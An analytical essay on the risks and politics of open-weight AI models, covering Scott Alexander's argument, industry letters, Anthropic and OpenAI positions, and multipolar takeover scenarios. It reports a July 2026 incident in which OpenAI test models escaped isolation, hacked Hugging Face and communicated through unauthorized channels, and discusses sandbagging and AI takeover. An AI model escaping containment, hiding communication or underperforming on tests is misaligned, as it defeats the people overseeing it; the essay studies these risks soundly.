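In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the threat of takeover by open-weight AI is limited, though he accepts that people cannot permanently align such systems because anyone can retrain them. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones. If the closed models are aligned and open models turn out to be dangerous, the closed models can use those months to warn people, prepare defences and plan. He expects defenders to have the advantage even after that.

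Alexander also notes a limit on what a rogue system could do: people can use an open-weight model, but without enormous computing power they can't improve it beyond the leading companies' models. He finds this less frightening than what he and others feared in 2016, that the key to advanced AI might be algorithms that could leak.

His argument openly depends on alignment, and he writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI. If the closed models are misaligned too, their warnings and plans may be worthless. But the leading companies would then be the greater danger because they have the strongest systems, and open release would add relatively little to that danger. Misalignment in the closed models would therefore be more a reason to worry about AI in general than an argument against open weights.

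The argument also assumes that the lead will last. Alexander's figure falls within current estimates of two to seven months, but those estimates compare models at release, and an old model can gain abilities later. A reader of the 2025 essay gave the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. By February 2025, people could cheaply teach it to reason through problems at length by fine-tuning it on about 1,000 examples, which had not been possible when it came out. The reader expected that people would one day be able to add the skills for replication to old models in the same way. If this guess is right, some of the weights that would make up a future threat are already public.

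### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack tests Alexander's assumption that closed developers have their models under control. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of several models, running with reduced safeguards, on systems that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got past that isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. They also communicated through unauthorized channels. An unreleased, highly capable research model was mainly responsible.

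OpenAI did not immediately realise that its models had carried out the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that the company found out after an internal investigation, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

The behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion had emerged in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, and the company called the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, and did not act on them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the monitoring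 used on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but OpenAI was not using that monitoring where it was needed.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate 91-page analysis. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of the earlier weeks, when the company could have prevented the attack.

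The incident shows that a well-funded developer with security staff can lose control of its models for a time. OpenAI had not published the models' weights, so the incident is not evidence that open release makes such a loss of control more likely. The models had also been given hacking tasks with weaker safeguards than usual, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how an office assistant built on an open-weight model would behave. The public record does not describe them continuing to run independently of OpenAI, which could shut down its own computers.

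A hobbyist would probably notice less than OpenAI did and have fewer people to help stop an agent that escaped, but would also be running a weaker model on far less hardware. With current models, the weaker model and limited hardware probably matter more than the poorer oversight, since a weak agent that nobody watches will usually fail.

### Whether anyone would act on a warning

The attack is also evidence that people may not use a warning well. The signs appeared inside the company best placed to understand them, and it still failed to act in time. If a developer can overlook trouble in its own systems, governments and rival companies may well overlook or dispute a warning about models that do not exist yet.

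The 2025 essay anticipated some of this. It said that profit-seeking companies were unlikely to report a serious loss of control, and noted that researchers had not agreed on what would count as one. It also predicted that some developers would keep publishing weights after a warning, and noted that no government had committed to stopping them. Reporting has been better than the essay predicted. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and later published a technical account. However, the attack had hit another company, which had noticed it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. A similar failure that stayed inside one laboratory would better test whether companies report such incidents.

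Developers have become less inclined to treat self-replication as a warning sign. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy once required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate autonomously, but that the 2026 version dropped this requirement. OpenAI moved replication to a category that does not delay a release. These companies may have judged that other abilities matter more. Even so, if a closed model became good at copying itself, that alone might no longer lead either company to take the steps it once planned.

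A test could also give no warning because the model deliberately underperforms. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no sign of models reasoning about doing this unprompted. But models can do it when told to, and the institute found that its detection methods worked less well on a larger model doing a complex task.

Alexander's view of politics makes the difficulty worse. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly once a disaster has begun, and he lists the Hugging Face incident among his examples. He is therefore content to wait for the first serious harm from crimes committed with open models to prompt governments to act. He makes an exception for takeover by a superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. But then people would have to make costly preparations during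 the six months of warning, before any visible disaster, which he says the public resists. Companies and their aligned AI systems might make many of these preparations without public support, but not all of them, since they can't compel other developers to keep weights private or other people to secure their computers.

### Stronger AI as a defence

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, relies less on political preparation. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes his reply to a complaint that the scenario ignores open models. He imagines that in 2028 a minor laboratory might publish a model as capable as a leading one from February 2027. By 2028, he thinks, an "army of superintelligences" would be working in the economy and the military. With access to intelligence agencies' data, they would probably discover a terrorist group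 using the open model to make a biological weapon. If the group did release something, the superintelligences would know how to limit the damage.

The essay objects that this amounts to worldwide surveillance of open-model users, backed by military force, which *AI 2027* never describes. It calls it doubtful that any country could impose such a system on the others, or build it by 2028. It adds that the early dangers have arrived before the superintelligences. This objection is strong if defenders have to watch everyone who owns a computer. But a rogue agent running on a large model would be easier to find than a few terrorists, because it needs scarce chips, and most of those are in data centres whose owners can check what their customers are running. The objection becomes strong again if models that fit on a home computer become dangerous.

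In reply to the 2025 essay, a researcher who works on controlling misaligned AI made a more modest version of Kokotajlo's case. He argued that the world is better off if at least some developers keep their models under control, even when others do not, because people can then use the controlled models to defend against the uncontrolled ones and to compete with them for resources. This requires the controlled models to be strong enough and defenders to be able to use them in time, but it does not require a superintelligence or worldwide surveillance.

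## Are many actors with capable AI safer than a few?

People who keep their AI models under control can defend against uncontrolled ones only if they hold enough of the world's AI. Open release affects that balance because it gives the same model to hospitals, rival companies, criminals and foreign governments at once. The danger depends on how many capable actors there are and how evenly matched they are. Developers often publish weights for commercial or national reasons that have little to do with either factor.

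### Why developers give weights away

A company can profit from a free product if it also sells something people want to use with it. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) gives the example of a software firm that offers a program for free and charges for support. Similarly, Alibaba makes the open-weight Qwen models and also rents out computing. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) suggests that people who use Qwen may bring more business to China's cloud companies. Start-ups have less to sell, but DeepSeek's success showed them that a strong open model brings attention, which helps them find investors and staff.

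Many Chinese developers are also short of chips. Webster notes that this makes it hard to serve customers and train the next model at the same time. If a developer publishes the weights, other companies can serve customers on their own chips. The developer gives up some revenue, but it could not have earned all of it anyway.

Publishing model weights can also increase a country's influence. Webster thinks people who build on Chinese technology may come to view China more favorably. Cheap Chinese models also undercut American companies' high prices, which suits Beijing while Washington restricts China's access to chips. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source but also said AI must stay secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

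Chinese developers now make the best open-weight models, well ahead of their American rivals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen together accounted for 14% of recent downloads of open models. It also found that downloads had become much less concentrated in a few models, developers and countries, but concentration began to rise again in 2025. Open release can therefore give many people access to models that only a few developers make.

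Governments and companies that can't build their own models often welcome open weights because they fear depending on those that can. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), warns that power may concentrate among those who control models, chips and data centres, at the expense of other countries' sovereignty. A ministry that runs a downloaded model doesn't have to worry that a foreign company will cut it off. But it still depends on others for the next model, and a developer that publishes one model isn't obliged to publish its successor. Bostrom similarly notes that a developer who can stop being open at any time has made no credible promise to share advanced AI.

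### How openness affects a race

Bostrom wrote before today's language models existed, and he mostly used "openness" to mean publishing source code and research. Publishing weights gives people a finished model without necessarily explaining how to build one. Much of his argument still applies to weights, because a rival can improve a published model instead of starting from nothing.

He distinguishes the control problem of making an advanced AI system do what its designers intend from the political problem of ensuring that the people who have such a system use it for the common good. Openness can make the control problem worse while easing part of the political problem.

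If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the front. A leader then can't pause without losing its place. Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six more months to make a finished system safe. With a year's lead, it can do this work and still be first, but if its lead is only four months, a rival can overtake it. A large group of rivals will probably include one that skips the safety work.

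The same pressure discourages any safeguard that makes an AI system less effective. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far ahead of its competitors could use it without falling behind, at least until someone found a faster safe method.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four months, but a rival that starts from a published model still needs enormous computing power to surpass the best closed one. A leading company probably faces more pressure from other leading companies, which may publish nothing, than from such rivals. Open models do add some commercial pressure, since customers who can get slightly older capabilities for free will pay only for something better.

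Bostrom thinks a closer race makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. This was one of the original arguments for OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of its founders, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Openness may also improve safety work. Tests of a system's ability give clearer feedback than tests of its safety, so developers can probably deceive themselves more easily about safety, and outside critics may help more with it.

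Bostrom tentatively judged that losing room for caution could increase the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might weigh this differently, because openness could bring medical and economic benefits sooner. He had few doubts about openness on safety methods and goals, which developers can largely share without publishing their models.

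### One overconfident developer is enough

A dangerous release can happen without a race, even if every developer means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered cases where several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for all of them. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, brought in a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

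Suppose that N developers each have a similar dangerous model, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of making a given mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten. The risk rises because more developers could make the mistake, even though each is no more careless.

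Shared evaluations can greatly reduce this risk. If all ten developers followed one evaluation that was wrong 10% of the time, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65% to 10%. Averaging ten separate judgements could reduce it further. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the average would wrongly favour release in only about one case in 40,000.

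Real evaluations would not come close to that figure, because evaluators use many of the same tests and overlook some of the same problems. Ten companies with no test for sycophancy could all miss it, and averaging their results would not help. Bostrom and colleagues add that people often disagree even after seeing the same evidence, and that sharing the evidence can spread dangerous information. The results also have to arrive in time, and CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 only after its release.

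A developer that can't consult the others can still require stronger evidence that publishing is beneficial. If it is the only one willing to publish, the others have probably noticed something that it missed. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, an actor that is the only one able to act should go ahead if it estimates any benefit. If three others could also act, it should go ahead only if the benefit it estimates is at least as large as a typical error in its estimate (one standard deviation).

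The simple formula could overstate or understate the risk of real releases. Developers' errors overlap, so if each is wrong 10% of the time, the chance is lower than 65%. But the formula also assumes that everyone wants what is best for the world. A company that expects to gain customers from a release has a reason to judge it safe, which raises p.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have often done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule against acting alone might not have had good results in the past. One reader replied that technology increasingly has global effects that nobody can reverse, so the historical record may be a poor guide. This reply is persuasive for model weights, which a developer can't withdraw after publishing them.

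The curse also works in reverse when a decision needs everyone's consent, because any one actor can then block it by mistake. If ten regulators each had a veto and an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, they would block about 65% of safe releases.

### Obedient AI in too many hands

The unilateralist's curse concerns mistakes. Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that wide distribution of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people can do, could be disastrous even if developers learned to make it reliably follow its owner's orders. The essay focuses on AGI that could improve itself.

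The first owners of an AGI could use it to stop everyone else from building one. Herd initially thought they probably wouldn't, because sabotage on that scale might fail or start a nuclear war. AGI would then spread to more and more owners, any of whom could order theirs to hide, build up its abilities and attack. Herd expects the first attacker to win, which would give vicious owners no reason to wait and make waiting dangerous even for peaceful ones. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which everyone would do better if nobody attacked but each has an incentive to attack.

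The number of owners matters even if each is unlikely to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner independently has a 1% chance of attacking in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year would be about 5% with five owners and 63% with 100. Herd thinks that people could survive if a few governments held capable AI systems, but not indefinitely. At the same 1% rate, five owners would have a 92% chance of at least one attack within 50 years. He points out that the world has survived nuclear weapons so far, but with only nine countries holding them.

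Governments might lower the 1% through treaties and the threat of retaliation, as nuclear states have tried to do. The argument's weakest step is the claim that the first attacker would probably win. An AI system that went into hiding would still need chips, electricity and factories, and large states have far more of all three. If those states could find and defeat a hidden attacker, many owners might coexist for a long time.

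Herd asked readers to prove him wrong, but none of their suggestions seemed workable to him. He came to expect that the first owners would try to stop the spread despite the danger. His argument applies much more to future systems than to today's open-weight models, because nobody has shown that today's models can secretly improve themselves until they could defeat a state.

### Many AIs as protection

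A world with one dominant AI has dangers too. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that whoever controlled it could impose their values permanently, and that the struggle for control would favour ruthless people. A single accident or theft could also affect everyone. Other countries might use their existing weapons first if they expected someone to take over the world, so a first strike is a risk with one dominant AI as well as with many.

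The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that people would be safer with many powerful AIs than with one. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have the same 10% chance of a good outcome. If many AIs share power, about a tenth of them will almost certainly be aligned and can act on people's behalf. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that this reasoning could fail if the AIs fought one another for long periods, because the fighting might kill people.

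The reasoning also depends on the AIs being different. If 20 AIs each had an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one was aligned would be 88%. If all 20 were versions of one model and shared its flaws, the chance could be as low as 10%. Bostrom warned that openness might make AIs more similar, because developers would build on the same code instead of inventing their own. The large number of products built on Qwen suggests he was right to worry. Open weights may increase the number of people with capable AI much more than the number of distinct models.

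Aligned AIs also have to survive long enough to help. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe a simple model of a contest between two AIs that both seek power. Let A be the time the first needs to prepare an attack, L the time by which the second lags behind, and D the time the second needs to prepare a defence. The first AI wins if:

A < L + D

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare. If the second AI is 120 days behind, it loses however quickly it could have built a defence. If it is 10 days behind and needs 15 days to build a defence, it is ready on day 25 and survives.

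A shorter lag therefore makes it more likely that several powers will coexist. If the leading developer published its newest weights immediately, the lag, L, would be close to zero for anyone with the hardware to run them. But an open-weight model that arrives four months later would come too late to stop an attack that takes a month. The theoretical model leaves out bargaining and assumes that the first AI attacks as soon as it can, so it is not a forecast. It still shows a serious weakness in relying on open models for protection against whoever has the best closed model.

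### Could aligned AIs keep up with the others?

Even if no AI wins at the start, aligned AIs might slowly lose ground. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a condition under which they would not. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the distant future, a similarly sized group of people has an equivalent strategy that would gain about as much. The name comes from a proof that in certain games the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could copy it.

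If the assumption holds, people with aligned AI and 90% of the world's resources should keep about 90% of the influence. That would be reassuring if most AI were aligned, but in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, only a tenth of the AIs are. Those AIs would probably keep about a tenth of the influence, and people's survival might depend on the goals of the other nine-tenths.

The assumption also requires aligned AIs to compete on equal terms. Suppose that careful owners begin with 90% of resources and careless owners with 10%. The careful owners check their AIs' decisions and avoid dangerous shortcuts, so their resources grow by 10% a year, while the careless owners' grow by 20%. After 26 years the careless owners have more. These growth rates are invented, but they illustrate how even a small difference in growth can eventually erase a large head start.

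Wei Dai criticised the assumption in the comments on Christiano's post. He thought that obedience itself could be such a handicap, because an AI that respects its owner's wishes will follow mistaken ones too. The owner may also reject a plan that is too complicated to understand, whereas a misaligned AI doesn't need anyone's approval.

Christiano replied that the owner could give a broad instruction, such as to gain resources while keeping the owner in control of them, and let the AI work out the details. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was assuming narrow instructions when he argued that such an AI was safe, and broad ones when he argued that it could compete. Christiano denied this but agreed that people might weaken their position by handing resources to an AI that turned out to be misaligned.

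A misaligned AI may have some strategies that people can't copy. For example, it could threaten the food supply or release a disease without endangering itself. People could threaten to cut off its electricity, but they need electricity too.

Imperfect alignment makes it even harder for today's models to compete with misaligned AIs on equal terms. If strangers can hijack an agent, they may use its owner's money and computing power for themselves. Misaligned AIs may also be unreliable, so a faulty model won't necessarily lose to them. But when careful and careless people use the same open weights, the careless can remove any restraint that slows the model down. Careful users have no better model to make up for this, so they would need some other advantage, most likely more computing power.

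### Open weights without equal computing power

Publishing weights gives everyone the same model, but those with more hardware can do more with it. Webster writes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A small company might run one copy, while a large state could run thousands and have them work on different parts of the same problem. Training a better model takes far more computing power still.

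*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses an economic model to compare actors who have alternatives to a published model with actors who don't. A powerful government may be able to build or buy something similar, so withholding weights mainly delays universities and small countries that can't. Release narrows the gap between them, but it can also make both skilled groups and opportunists more capable of attacks. The paper allows for delays between release and effective use, because people have to combine a model with computing power, data, staff and ways of working.

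The paper compares open weights with the cheap drones that have helped Ukraine defend itself against a larger and better-equipped army. It notes that the comparison is limited, since people can copy weights almost for free, whereas someone has to build and maintain every drone. Someone also has to build and maintain the chips that run a model, so copying the weights doesn't make a small country the equal of a large one.

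Bostrom expected openness to make computing power more important, because developers would no longer differ much in their algorithms. Influence over advanced AI would then follow existing wealth and political power more closely, which some people might prefer to one company gaining control through a lucky discovery. But he also thought that if everyone had enough computing power and needed only one final idea, openness would make it easier for a small group to find that idea and take control.

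Boaz Barak, a computer scientist affiliated with Harvard and OpenAI, describes a trade-off between control and distribution in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Restricting access to AI can hinder terrorists, but it gives more power to the people who still have access. Distributing AI widely can limit that power, but some recipients will be dangerous. Barak rejects both extremes and wants narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

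Barak thinks unequal computing power could help defenders. If well-intentioned people have much more of it than attackers do, they may be able to anticipate attacks and find strategies the attackers have not thought of. That would make open release safer, but the same inequality could help a government or company dominate everyone else. Barak is especially worried about AI that does the work of government officials, because it might not resign or leak if a leader told it to pursue political opponents.

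Barak proposes giving strong AI to courts, legislators, journalists and the public so that they can monitor those in power. With open weights, a newspaper could analyse leaked documents on its own computers without sending them to a company that the government might pressure. The newspaper would have far less computing power than a ministry, but reading documents requires much less of it than monitoring a whole population.

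However, most of the distribution Barak defends doesn't require open weights. Nearly a billion people use ChatGPT through a service that OpenAI can monitor. He argues that a North Korean intelligence officer might risk a refusal but would fear detection much more, because it could expose the whole operation. Barak's employer sells this kind of access, although he writes that the opinions are his own. A monitored service can spread the benefits of AI widely, but the company or its government can cut off users at any time.

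### One leader, a few equals, or open models close behind

An actor that is far ahead has the most room to pause for safety work, and it may be able to stop others from building dangerous systems. But everyone else then depends on its good intentions and its ability to align its AI. *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* (2025), a mathematical study of hostile countries that is not about AI, found that when one country has more power than all the others combined, only that country is secure.

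Getting to that position may also be dangerous. Barak imagines a scenario in which people first blame AI for job losses, and then computing power runs short. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government restricts new models to laboratories and national security work. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. Closing access could therefore make the race between the two countries more dangerous, even if it kept the best models away from terrorists.

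A few equally capable actors can restrain one another, and five governments can negotiate more easily than 500 companies. Herd thought people might survive under this arrangement for a time. But the study of hostile countries found that when no country dominates, all of them may be in a precarious position. None can safely pause alone, so pausing for months of safety work would require an agreement that lets each country check whether the others are complying.

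A few equally powerful actors can also dominate everyone else. In one of CFG's scenarios, a series of crises over fake videos pushes the United States toward restricting open models, and a few companies consolidate their control of AI. One version of the ending raises the possibility that not even governments could challenge them.

The third case, in which open models follow closely behind a few leaders, most resembles the situation in late 2026. Open models make it harder for the leading companies to charge whatever they like, and they let smaller countries keep using AI without the leaders' permission. But open models also arm many more potential attackers, and they provide little protection against a leader that turns hostile, because the leader has a newer model and much more computing power.

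CFG imagines how this case could go wrong. A fictional company, OmniAI, matches the leading closed model after four months and publishes the weights with new protections against harmful fine-tuning. Researchers break the protections within months, and hackers use the modified model to overwhelm small companies and local governments. Small businesses then have to buy protection from the closed developers, and governments in the United States, Europe and China ban the publication of very large models. The scenario illustrates how openness could strengthen the closed developers, even though it was meant to restrain them.

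Open models are most valuable as a check on power when they help people do things that need little computation, such as investigating a government or running a business independently. For those purposes, a world with open models close behind the leading ones is probably better than one in which a few companies control all access. For an ability such as designing a pathogen, where a single attack could kill millions and defences take years to build, each additional holder adds danger and does very little to restrain the leading developers. In that case, a few holders who monitor one another would be safer, provided that none could defeat the rest.

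## Should advanced models be released openly?

Open models can help restrain powerful companies in some fields and are dangerous in others, so a government might want to allow some releases and stop the rest. In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering the cruder step of banning Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot AI had just unveiled Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models and would be free to download. Leading American AI companies, including Anthropic, opposed a ban but disagreed about how dangerous open models are and what the government should do instead.

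### The July letter

On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face. Microsoft hosted the same text and kept adding names, so published counts vary by date. PPC Land reported 77 organisations around 27 July, Willison (2026) reported 235 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*, and EconoTimes reported more than 270 by 3 August in *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX signed after the first 25.

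The signatories want the US government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They argue that open weights let a hospital or a factory build on a strong model without training one, that competition lowers prices, and that suppliers can't lock in customers who hold the weights.

Proponents of open release concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that outsiders can find flaws in open models and help fix them. They add that if everyone relies on a few closed models, each one is a single point of failure, and a handful of companies control a technology that the rest of society needs.

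Some of the signatories know the flaws of open models well. CrowdStrike, one of the first 25 to sign, had already found that political triggers in prompts could lead DeepSeek-R1 to write insecure code.

Events that month supported parts of the letter. OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI realising, and Hugging Face investigated with an open model because closed ones refused to help. But these events don't establish that defenders gain more than attackers when a developer publishes a model. Flaws in a model are also harder to repair than flaws in code, which weakens the letter's comparison with open-source software.

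The letter does not specify a level of ability at which a developer should keep a model closed. It asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If the government took that literally, it would act only after someone had used a public model to hurt people, and by then nobody could withdraw the model.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also rejected the ban that officials were discussing, writing that it would shield American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American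 businesses.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether that government publishes its weights, and he thinks the worst model might be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. He also fears cyberattacks, biological attacks and misaligned models, and he thinks open weights may add to these risks because developers can't easily guard, monitor or withdraw them.

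He therefore proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and acting against companies that distil American models on an industrial scale. He also wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

Amodei reads the letter as claiming that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where a defence can take years. The letter is more cautious than he suggests. It says that openness "may be" an important path to safety, and it never directly claims that defenders gain more. His objection still matters, because the letter's case against restricting even very capable models is much weaker if broad access doesn't favour defenders.

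Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, calls Anthropic's statement ambiguous. Amodei had praised harmless open models and called for tests, but he had not said what should happen to an open model that failed one, and the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

By the end of November he had gone further, calling for blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that his proposal would let a regulator forbid the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

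*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which contains the proposal, argues that whether people can misuse an AI system "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". A closed developer could satisfy a regulator by adding filters and monitoring, but an open-weight developer has no equivalent because nobody yet knows how to make safeguards that withstand determined tampering. A rule that set the same requirements for open and closed models would therefore probably stop the most capable open models first. Anthropic can still truthfully deny that it wants to ban open weights as a category, and Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open models safer. But supporters of the letter have good reason to expect his rule to block some of the releases they want to protect.

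### OpenAI's warning

Three weeks after OpenAI signed the letter, its president, Greg Brockman, warned companies about open-weight models in *The Defender's Window*. He wrote that several were only a few months behind the frontier in hacking, and that another, due at the end of August, seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The post links to this model without naming it, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* identifies it as GLM-5.3.

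Brockman urged companies to use AI to find and fix their own flaws before attackers found them, but he did not ask Z.ai to withhold the weights. To demonstrate this approach, he had GPT-5.6 Sol examine his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, many probably harmless on their own, and then fixed them in about an hour.

Brockman's warning does not contradict OpenAI's signature, since someone can expect a release to cause harm and still think a ban would be useless. The warning is harder to reconcile with the letter's position on what defenders need. Since earlier in the year, OpenAI had been giving only trusted defenders access to its models' hacking abilities. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* says early access to frontier models gives defenders an advantage over attackers who use open-weight ones. By that reasoning, defenders are safer when their models are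 better than the public's, rather than comparable. On hacking, Brockman and Amodei appear to agree more with each other than with the letter.

### What the companies stand to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, so users of open models could become its main customers (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Nvidia also has an interest in selling chips to China, which Amodei wants to prevent. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy one of Nvidia's advanced chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

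Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers on which customers can run open models. Other signatories save money by using open models. A co-founder of the delivery company DoorDash said that it sends some internal tasks to the open model Kimi. SpaceX owns the company that makes the programming tool Cursor and that built one of its models on Kimi.

OpenAI sells closed models, so cheap open ones compete with it. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear government control more than this competition, since it had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI can also use open release against rivals. Willison (2026) reproduces an October 2022 email in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed publishing a model about as capable as GPT-3. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new companies to get funding. OpenAI also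 sells the kind of security tools that Brockman recommends.

Anthropic sells closed models too, and had its stock market debut on 19 November. It could afford required tests more easily than a start-up could. Fortune (2026) reports that the technology investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. But Amodei opposed the ban that would have most directly protected Anthropic from cheap Chinese models, and he supports exempting less capable models from tests.

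These interests are good reasons to check each company's claims, but they don't predict its position very well. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all depend on selling closed models, but only Anthropic refused to sign.

### Should America build its own?

By November, some congressional critics of Chinese models wanted the United States to compete with those models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a report from two House committees that recommended building up American open models. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American requests through the marketplace OpenRouter, measured in tokens. This figure excludes models that companies run privately, but OpenRouter's customers may be unusually willing to try cheap models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

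Uren supports the recommendation but finds the report vague about security. The report warns that Chinese models may have flaws that ordinary tests miss, but American models may have them too. DoorDash told the committees that it treats all model output as untrusted, which is a sensible precaution whichever country the model comes from.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants American open models to be safer as well as more competitive. He proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars, payable only to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He also proposes that federal agencies favour secure American open models where they need to customise a model or run it themselves, and that closed developers sell the right to distil their models.

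Hedlin thinks the United States could then share its safety methods with China, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. If both countries published advanced models, they would also make comparable promises in any agreement on safety standards, and China would have less reason to suspect the United States of trying to cripple its industry.

Safer American models would help honest users, who could choose one that resists hijacking, but they would do very little to stop attackers, who can use the least restricted model from any country. Hedlin's plan reduces misuse only if Chinese developers also adopt the safety methods, and no such methods exist yet for hacking skill. Payment on delivery is a reasonable way to fund the search for them, since the government would lose little if it failed. However, the safety standard would have to cover deliberate tampering, or the government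 could spend billions on models that refuse harmful requests only until someone retrains them.

The libertarian Cato Institute considers government restriction the greater danger, since it could hold back innovation and limit access to information. It acknowledges valid concerns about cybersecurity and about Chinese models in certain infrastructure, but denies that open models are inherently more dangerous. Its article wrongly names Claude as the attacker of Hugging Face, though this error doesn't affect the argument about liberty. The article also cites a finding that open models reach more than 90% of closed models' performance. That makes them more useful and their misuse more serious.

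### Waiting for the first disaster

Alexander is neutral about open weights and doubts they can last, but he advises people who worry about AI not to spend effort on a ban. He argues that supporters of open models are numerous and sure they are right, so safety advocates would use up their influence and still lose. In his view, if open models are as harmful as he expects, criminals will cause a limited disaster and a frightened government will restrict the models anyway. If defenders cope, people will keep a technology they can own.

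He writes that nobody admits to leading a campaign for a ban and that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a harder line in *AI #179 Part 2*, where one heading is "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". That is a judgement about safety, though not necessarily a call for a ban.

Alexander's argument is fairly convincing for hacking. Criminals attack many separate targets, so the damage would probably grow over months, and he expects a government to act long before the internet collapses.

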